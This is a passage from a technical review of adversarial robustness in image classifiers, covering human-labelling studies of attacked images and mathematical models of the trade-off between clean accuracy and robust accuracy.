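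The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model responds to patterns that people ignore. This error also produces sensitivity examples, and adversarial training is designed to reduce it. The relabelled digits of Tramèr and colleagues test for the opposite error, in which a model does not respond to a change that people notice. A model can improve on one test and get worse on the other.

ABS, the classifier with a generative model for each digit, came first on the built MNIST images. On the ℓ0 invariance examples, however, it did worse than the undefended network tested in 2020, though slightly better than the one tested in 2019. Both results may come from its design, because ABS gives a digit a high probability only if its model of that digit can produce something close to the image. Random-looking patterns resemble no digit, so ABS can give all ten a low rating, as people do. But an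 ℓ0 invariance example differs from the original digit in only a few pixels, so its model of the original digit may still fit most of the image well.

### Gradients and attacks that people can interpret

Early evidence that robust models resemble people came from their gradients. Tsipras and colleagues made images showing how strongly a change to each pixel would affect the loss. These images looked like noise for undefended networks, but for robust networks they followed edges and other visible features of the object.

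They also attacked robust and undefended networks with perturbations far beyond the limit used in training. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 4.7, about 15 times that limit. Images made by attacking a robust network often looked like another class, while those made by attacking an undefended one often looked like noisy copies of the original. Blending an original with its attacked version gave a plausible sequence of images between the two classes.

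In this work, the researchers judged agreement by whether they themselves recognised something meaningful in the pictures. They called the gradient experiments exploratory and didn't ask other people to label anything. A gradient that follows the outline of a dog indicates that the outline affects the network's output, but the network could still put the boundary between dogs and cats in a different place from people.

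Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested such attacks on 119 people recruited online. They used ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, including dogs, birds and insects, and attacked four versions of ResNet-50. One was undefended, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine classes.

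Attacks on the undefended network hardly changed people's answers. Attacks of size 30 on the network trained against attacks of size 3 changed about 90% of them. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in a real picture of the target class, within the same size limit, had no such effect.

The results did not depend much on the starting picture. Pictures from the internet and social media gave a success rate of 55%, and random noise gave 70%, although images made from noise often looked unconvincing. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds also made little difference, whereas the earlier attacks on undefended networks had a clear effect only on people's quicker answers.

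Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of about 130, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects people's answers. But 30 is ten times the limit used in training. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, it is about 20/255 per value. The usual ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet is 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 size of at most about 6. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that attacks within the usual limit would mislead people this often.

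Here a model agrees with people when a change that alters its answer also alters theirs. On this measure the robust networks are much closer to people, but on these images they are still too sensitive rather than over-robust. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a separately trained copy of the robust network did before their answers changed equally often. The experiment was unlikely to find over-robustness, because the attack looks for changes that the model responds to.

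Attacks changed people's answers most efficiently when the network was trained at 3, less efficiently when it was trained at 10, and much less efficiently when it was trained at 1. Targeted attacks on ℓ∞-trained networks were significantly weaker than those on ℓ2-trained ones. The same difference between norms appeared in the MNIST ratings but not on CIFAR-10, where the two robust networks had nearly equal correlations on the built images.

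### Large changes that leave the model's answer intact

An attack can also search for changes that the model ignores, as Borji's attack in the previous section does. If a step leaves the altered image closer to the original than the required ℓ2 distance, the attack moves it out to that distance.

In this design, a model agrees with people if people can still recognise the original object whenever the model keeps its answer. The five people in the pilot usually could not recognise the object when the changes were large, but their accuracy was about as low on images with random noise of the same size. They recognised 63% of the attacked images and 50% of the noisy ones at size 5, and 8% and 5% at size 16. Neither difference is reliable with so few answers, so the size of the change may explain most of the loss of recognition.

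Borji also used other networks as stand-ins for people. At size 16, a separately trained VGG-11 correctly labelled 48.5% of the attacked images and 14.5% of the noisy ones. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, correctly labelled 24% of the attacked images. On MNIST, a second network correctly labelled 94% of the digits after the largest change, so by this measure the problem barely appeared there. These percentages are weak evidence about people, because people recognised far fewer of the most heavily changed CIFAR-10 images than VGG-11 did.

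The attack worked as well on the robust network as on the undefended one. Across all the defences Borji tested on CIFAR-10, the correlation between ordinary robust accuracy and resistance to this attack was about −0.02. This is weak evidence of how the two are related, because the attack succeeded almost every time and resistance therefore barely varied.

The null result also does not show whether the robust network agreed with people, because nobody labelled the images made for it. Lowering a robust network's loss for "dog" may add visible dog features, as the pictures in Tsipras and colleagues' paper suggest. People might then still see a dog after a large change, in which case the network would be correct to keep its answer. Asking people to label the images made for both networks would settle this.

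Other evidence suggests that adding visible features works only for some classes. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, changing random noise until each network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. Most of the results still looked like noise, even for robust networks. Only the horse, dog and deer were recognisable in samples from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, and nothing was recognisable in samples from one with 43.21%.

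They also measured how varied the images accepted by each network were, using the participation ratio

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. The result is 1 if they vary along a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally along all of them. For an undefended network it was about 3,060, for the most robust networks about 250, and for real photographs of one class about 10. Robust networks are thus more selective, and their recognisable samples came from the classes with the lowest values.

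Salvatore and colleagues conclude that even the best networks accept far more images than people do. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since people can also recognise a cat in a drawing or a noisy photograph. The 90% threshold is also unusually strict for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they label correctly. But the threshold can't explain why the networks were so confident about images that looked like noise.

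### What agreement means in each study

Studies that report better or worse agreement with people often measure different things.

| Study | How the researchers obtained the images | What counts as agreement | Result for robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Moved digits towards other digits and selected those that people relabelled | The model gives the new human label | Worse than undefended models |
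| Bartoldson and colleagues | Attacked a robust model and selected its failures | People make the same change of label as the model | Agreement on some images; no undefended model tested |
| Golan and colleagues | Searched for images on which two models disagree | The model's probabilities correlate with people's ratings | Better on built images, except for ℓ∞ training on MNIST; worse on ordinary ones |
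| Tsipras and colleagues | Displayed gradients and made large attacks | The researchers recognise meaningful features | Better |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Attacked each model | People's answers also change, or move to the target class | Better for ℓ2 training |
| Borji | Made large changes that keep the model's answer | People still recognise the original class | Not tested with people |
| Reznik and colleagues | Generated images on which two robust models disagree | The model and a person choose the same class out of two | Below agreement between people; no undefended model tested |

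The first and fifth rows are compatible because the studies selected images in opposite ways. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether models respond to changes selected because people respond to them, while Gaziv and colleagues tested whether people respond to changes selected because models do. Neither result shows how often people and models agree overall. Estimating that rate would require showing the same images to people and to both kinds of model, including images with changes that affect only people, only the models, both or neither.

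The choice of images similarly affects the result when researchers compare networks with one another. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that networks trained for greater ℓ2 robustness agreed with each other less often on ordinary images, but more often on images designed to reproduce one network's internal response to a target picture. The researchers made each of these images by changing a picture of another class until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the target. For undefended networks the result still looked like the starting picture, but for robust networks it contained recognisable parts of the target.

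In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues showed people images of this kind, which they call metamers. According to Reznik and colleagues, people tended to recognise a model's metamers when other models did. An image that only one model recognises therefore probably depends on features specific to that model.

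*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares models with people on final labels, and also on judgements of image similarity and surface gloss, the spread of answers to uncertain images, and the parts of a picture that support an answer. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares models with brain recordings from macaques. Nine adversarially trained ImageNet models had an average correlation of 0.27 with decisions decoded from the macaques' visual areas, slightly lower than that of ordinary models. Robust models trained in similar ways had a much higher correlation with one another, 0.69, so similarity among robust models is not evidence that they resemble biological vision.

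Among networks that are already robust, the more robust ones may not match people better. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional networks, which matched people's choices between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. They found no significant relationship between this agreement and accuracy under PGD, clean accuracy or network size, though with 17 networks they could have missed a moderate one. They point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training images. Their generated pictures could fall outside that distance, where the training does not directly determine the class boundaries.

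## Mathematical models of the trade-off

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in most of the experiments above, but experiments alone can't show whether it has to. Theorists therefore study why accuracy falls in artificial classification problems simple enough to solve exactly. In some of these problems, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In others such a classifier exists, but accuracy falls because there are too few training examples, the training objective is wrong, or the limit on the attacker's changes doesn't match what people see. Each proof applies to real images only to the extent that the images meet its assumptions.

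### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- the strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95, and −y otherwise;
- each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak features to be much more than 95% accurate.

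An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. A mean of 0.03 becomes −0.03, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, and their average gives the right class only 0.1% of the time. The same shift hardly changes the strong feature, which is 1 or −1.

Theorem 2.1 covers every possible classifier for this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η is at most

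p δ / (1 − p)

For the proof, let A be the classifier's error rate when the strong and weak features point to the same class. Let B be the rate at which it follows the strong feature when they conflict. On clean data, the weak features point to the right class, and under the attack they point to the wrong one. This gives

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A

Since p is at least one half, the second quantity can't exceed p/(1 − p) times the first, which proves the theorem.

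A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of the 5% of clean examples where that feature is wrong. The attack makes the weak features conflict with the strong one in the same way in the other 95% of examples. The classifier can't distinguish these from the natural conflicts, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. The bound rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone. More data would not raise these bounds, because they apply even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

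Whether the attack changes the correct answer depends on which features people use. Suppose an attacked example has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. Among clean examples with those values, class −1 outnumbers class +1 by more than a million to one. A classifier that switches to −1 therefore gives the most probable answer but is scored as wrong. Tsipras and colleagues assume that people ignore the weak features, which are brittle. People who used only the strong feature would keep their answer under attack, but would be right on only 95% of clean examples. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the best models on some benchmarks.

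The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but not its size. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier adversarially trained on this problem uses only the strong feature, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%. The best CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, a gap the model doesn't produce.

A linear classifier for the digits 5 and 7 fits the model better. At ε = 0.2, adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy on the training digits from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised its accuracy under attack from 13.69% to 76.05%. The test figures must contain a misprint, since the robust classifier's accuracy is higher under attack than without one. Tsipras and colleagues also trained ordinary linear classifiers on only the pixels that correlated best with the label. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as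 the model predicts.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images. They call a dataset r-separated if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. On such a dataset, a classifier that gives each image the class of the nearest image in the dataset stays correct when an attacker moves an original image by less than r, because the altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

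Half the smallest distance between classes is therefore the largest ε at which no two balls around differently labelled images overlap. (The ball around an image contains every image within ε of it.) Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distances between training images:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | ε in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.3, sometimes 0.4 |
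| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 | 8/255, sometimes 16/255 |
| SVHN, without three faulty images | 0.094 | 12/255 | 8/255 |

The margin is wide on CIFAR-10 and narrower on MNIST. Yang and colleagues compare the MNIST distance with an ε of 0.1, which makes the margin look wider than it is at the usual 0.3. At 0.4, the balls around the closest pair of digits overlap, and no classifier can be robust on both. But few digits are that close together. Park and colleagues give 0.927 as the average of the smallest distances, apparently taken over pairs of classes, and half of that is 0.46, which is still above 0.4. This is consistent with the certified accuracy of nearly 88% that one network reached at ε = 0.4.

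Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it isn't intrinsic to image classification. They object to Theorem 2.1 because its normal distributions extend without limit, which makes the two classes overlap, while the classes in real datasets are well separated.

The measured distances can't settle this, because a finite sample from overlapping classes can also look well separated. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one feature, and two examples with thousands of features nearly always differ a lot in at least one. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 10,000, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart. At ε = 0.06, the balls around two examples don't overlap if the examples are more than 0.12 apart, so the sample would easily pass the separation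 test, even though the theorem rules out an accurate and robust classifier at that ε.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the datasets and don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. But because the test sets contain no close pairs of images from different classes, they argue that such pairs must be rare in the distribution, and they still expect high accuracy and robustness there.

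But the classifier in their proof needs access to every image in each class, including the test images. Park and colleagues tried the nearest-image rule with only the training images and ℓ∞ distance, and it mislabelled 21.08% of MNIST test images and 81.77% of CIFAR-10 test images. (Their table labels these figures "accuracy", but the text treats them as error rates, which is the only plausible reading.) Such errors can occur because a test image can be far from every image of another class and still be even farther from the training images of its own. One simple rule's failure doesn't show that better classifiers are impossible, so it doesn't establish Park and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off is intrinsic to the pixel space.

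### Images that are not in the dataset

The distances also don't account for images inside the balls that aren't in the dataset. At ε = 0.3, no two MNIST balls overlap, yet people gave a different label to 21 of 100 digits altered within that limit. On CIFAR-10, the balls don't overlap until ε exceeds 27/255, yet people gave different labels to some images altered by only 8/255. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would give all of these altered images their original labels.

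Half the class distance is thus the largest ε at which a model can fit every label in the dataset, but those labels may stop matching what people see at a much smaller ε.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, test CIFAR-10 classifiers on random noise of size 27/255 and treat any resulting loss of accuracy as avoidable in theory. This assumption is safer for random noise than for attacks, because random noise is unlikely to make an image look like a different object. In their experiments, training with small amounts of noise slightly improved clean accuracy. This is evidence against a trade-off for random noise, but robustness to noise transfers poorly to attacks.

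### Too few training examples

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that unlimited data removes the trade-off if no permitted change to an image alters its correct label. A classifier's robust error is never lower than its clean error. By assumption, the most accurate classifier gives the same answer under every permitted change, so its two errors are equal and no other classifier can have a lower robust error. The same classifier is therefore best on both measures, and with enough data both standard and adversarial training should find it, provided the network can represent it.

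Schmidt and colleagues calculated how much training data robustness can require. In their problem, each of two classes has a typical pattern of d values, each roughly 1 or −1, and one pattern is the negative of the other. Each example is its class's pattern plus random noise of size σ in every feature, where σ can grow in proportion to d^(1/4). A single training example is enough to train a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error. The classifier's weights are that example's features multiplied by its label.

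These weights are mostly noise when d is large. On clean examples the noise largely cancels out across features, but an attacker can shift each feature against the sign of its weight, so the damage adds up. Averaging n training examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the total damage is about ε·d·σ/√n, while the correct pattern contributes about d to the score. The classifier withstands the attack once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

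Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any method's expected robust accuracy is close to 50%, the same as guessing. The formula contains unknown constants, so although √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, CIFAR-10 doesn't necessarily need 55 times as many photographs. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, reports that the size of the gap depends on the distribution.

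A second problem from Schmidt and colleagues shows how much the data distribution matters. Every feature is 1 or −1, like a black-and-white pixel, and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. If the classifier first rounds each feature to 1 or −1, it removes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough. In experiments, fixed thresholds in the first layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Both results fit the theory, since only the MNIST images are nearly black and white.

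These theorems explain why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because in both problems a classifier that has learned to be robust is also accurate on clean examples.

Raghunathan and colleagues study the loss of clean accuracy using a linear prediction problem in which every label is correct. Suppose the true rule is 2x₁ + 0x₂ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many weights fit this example, and the learner chooses the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 2, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (1, 1, 1).

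The extra example reduced the error in the first weight from 2 to 1, but raised the error in the second from 0 to 1. Although the example gave correct information about one combination of features, it makes predictions worse if x₂ varies much more than x₁. With independent features of mean 0 and variances of 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂, the average squared error on new data rises from 4 to 10. One more well-chosen example would determine all three weights and remove the error.

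Their second illustration is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a smooth curve to a few points. A straight line through the points is nearly right everywhere. When the learner must also fit copies of each point shifted slightly sideways, the curve has to be flat near every point and bends far from the staircase elsewhere.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove their theorems by assuming that labels are noise-free, that changes to the input never alter the correct label, and that the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data. Large networks resemble this learner in that they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways, but it is less clear which of those ways training favours. For some images, the human studies also contradict the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

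Several measurements support a finite-data explanation. The loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank with more labelled images, although Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, might reconcile these results. In that work, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing if attacks are weak, but it never disappears if attacks are strong enough to change the true answer.

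Yang and colleagues also found that robust networks generalize poorly from training to test images. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points for an undefended network. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training and usually reduces overfitting. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Dropout could not have improved both if the network had already reached the limit of the trade-off, so part of the accuracy loss on SVHN came from the training method. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, at 0.9 and 2.4 points.

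### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the training objective. Write P(x) for the true probabilities of the classes given an image x, and Q(x) for the model's probabilities. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are equal. The usual robust error and the proposed replacement, SCORE, are

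usual: E [ max over x′ of KL( P(x) ‖ Q(x′) ) ]

SCORE: E [ max over x′ of KL( P(x′) ‖ Q(x′) ) ]

SCORE differs from the usual robust error only in taking the target from the altered image instead of the original. Suppose a picture is a frog with probability 90% and a deer with probability 10%, and a slight change makes it 60% and 40%. A model that reports exactly these probabilities has a usual error of 0.23 on this pair and a SCORE of zero, so the perfectly accurate model isn't the best robust model under the usual definition. Adversarial training pushes the model's probabilities to stay constant within the ball of allowed changes around each image, which makes the model too smooth.

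SCORE is hard to minimise directly because nobody knows how the true probabilities change between nearby images. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this, but the estimates were too noisy. They instead replaced the KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which gives

| usual − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ usual + C

where both errors use the new distance and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball. Reducing the usual error helps at first. Once it falls below C, the model is smoother than the truth and SCORE must eventually rise. In a one-dimensional example, SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell below about 0.12, the value of C there. This could explain why long adversarial training often overfits.

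In practice, the change means training with squared error instead of KL divergence. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the TRADES method, squared error with a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%, averaged over five runs. With PGD training, the gains were 0.3 and 1.2 points, respectively. For a larger network trained with a million synthetic images, clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.10% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.73% to 61.51%, despite half as many passes through the data.

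The method improves the trade-off, but this only weakly supports the theory behind it, because the distances that the theory covers most directly worked badly. Squared error also changes how much weight training gives to difficult images, and the learning rates differed, so either may explain some of the improvement. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

For testing, SCORE assumes that the most probable class stays the same throughout each ball, even if its probability changes. Under this assumption, the old and new definitions give the same robust accuracy, so SCORE keeps the standard benchmark. The relabelled images at 8/255 violate the assumption. Without it, SCORE would count an error whenever the model's label differed from the human label of the altered image, including on invariance examples. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded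 due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes the same two requirements, correctness at every nearby point and agreement with the label at the centre, and notes that the first is harder to meet when labels are uncertain.

### Norms that do not track human labels

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the norm itself. They define a distance measure as tracking human labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. The usual norms do not meet this definition. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is invisible.

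No choice of ε handles both changes. A model robust at an ε of 19 or more must still label the pineapple "goldfinch", which makes the pineapple image an invariance example. If ε is below 19, the robustness requirement doesn't cover the noise, so the model may change its answer when people would not.

Too large an ε forces the first error, but a smaller ε allows the second without forcing it. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither error, though it would fail a robustness test at 19.

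Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that tracks human labels is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a measure, one example of each class is enough to classify any image, because the nearest example always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a measure, in which the distance between two images is 0 if they have the same label and 1 otherwise.

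The proof depends on a very demanding definition, which requires every possible 3 to be closer to a given 3 than any other digit is, however different the handwriting. Avoiding forced errors requires a much weaker condition, that ε be smaller than the smallest change that alters the human label of any image. The theorem therefore leaves room for useful robustness at small ε, though the limit on ε may be very low for images with small or faint objects.

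### Features that are too robust

A feature can predict the labels in a dataset without being what people use to judge the class, as with the count of bright pixels in MNIST digits. Tramèr and colleagues adapted the model of Tsipras and colleagues to show how such a feature distorts a robustness test. People judge the class by the sign of feature 1, which is always 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. Feature 2 is either 1 or −1. Among all possible images, it is almost unrelated to the class, matching it, for example, 50.5% of the time. The dataset is a cleaned-up selection of images in which feature 2 matches the class far more often, say 95.5% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also assume that a small share of the dataset's labels, here 1%, are wrong.

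| | Classifier using feature 1 | Classifier using feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 94.5% |
| Feature value in class +1, then after a change of 0.99 | 0.5, then −0.49 | 1, then 0.01 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.49 | 99% | 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | 0% | 94.5% |
| Agreement with people at ε = 0.99, worst case | 100% | 0% |

At ε = 0.99 the robustness test ranks the classifiers in the wrong order. An attacker can reverse feature 1, and people then see the other class. The classifier that uses feature 1 changes its answer with them and scores zero. The one that uses feature 2 never changes its answer and scores 94.5%. Its clean accuracy is also high, so nothing in the dataset reveals the problem. (The full model adds many weak features, which make an ordinary classifier vulnerable to tiny changes, as in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues.)

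Below ε = 0.5, the test ranks them correctly, and adversarial training would favour feature 1. The harm in this model comes entirely from choosing ε above the point where the human label changes, but real images have no single point where this happens.

For MNIST, there is good evidence that features of this kind exist. A network that is provably robust at ε = 0.4 on most test digits must use features that predict the labels even after changes that people respond to. Nobody has shown this for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

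The distances measured by Yang and colleagues also help explain why such models can fit their training data. A model can be robust on two differently labelled images only if the balls around them don't overlap, and on MNIST these balls hardly ever overlap, even at a radius of 0.4. The wide gaps between classes allow both a classifier that agrees with people on attacked images and an over-robust one, because the dataset contains no images in the gaps to show where the human label changes.
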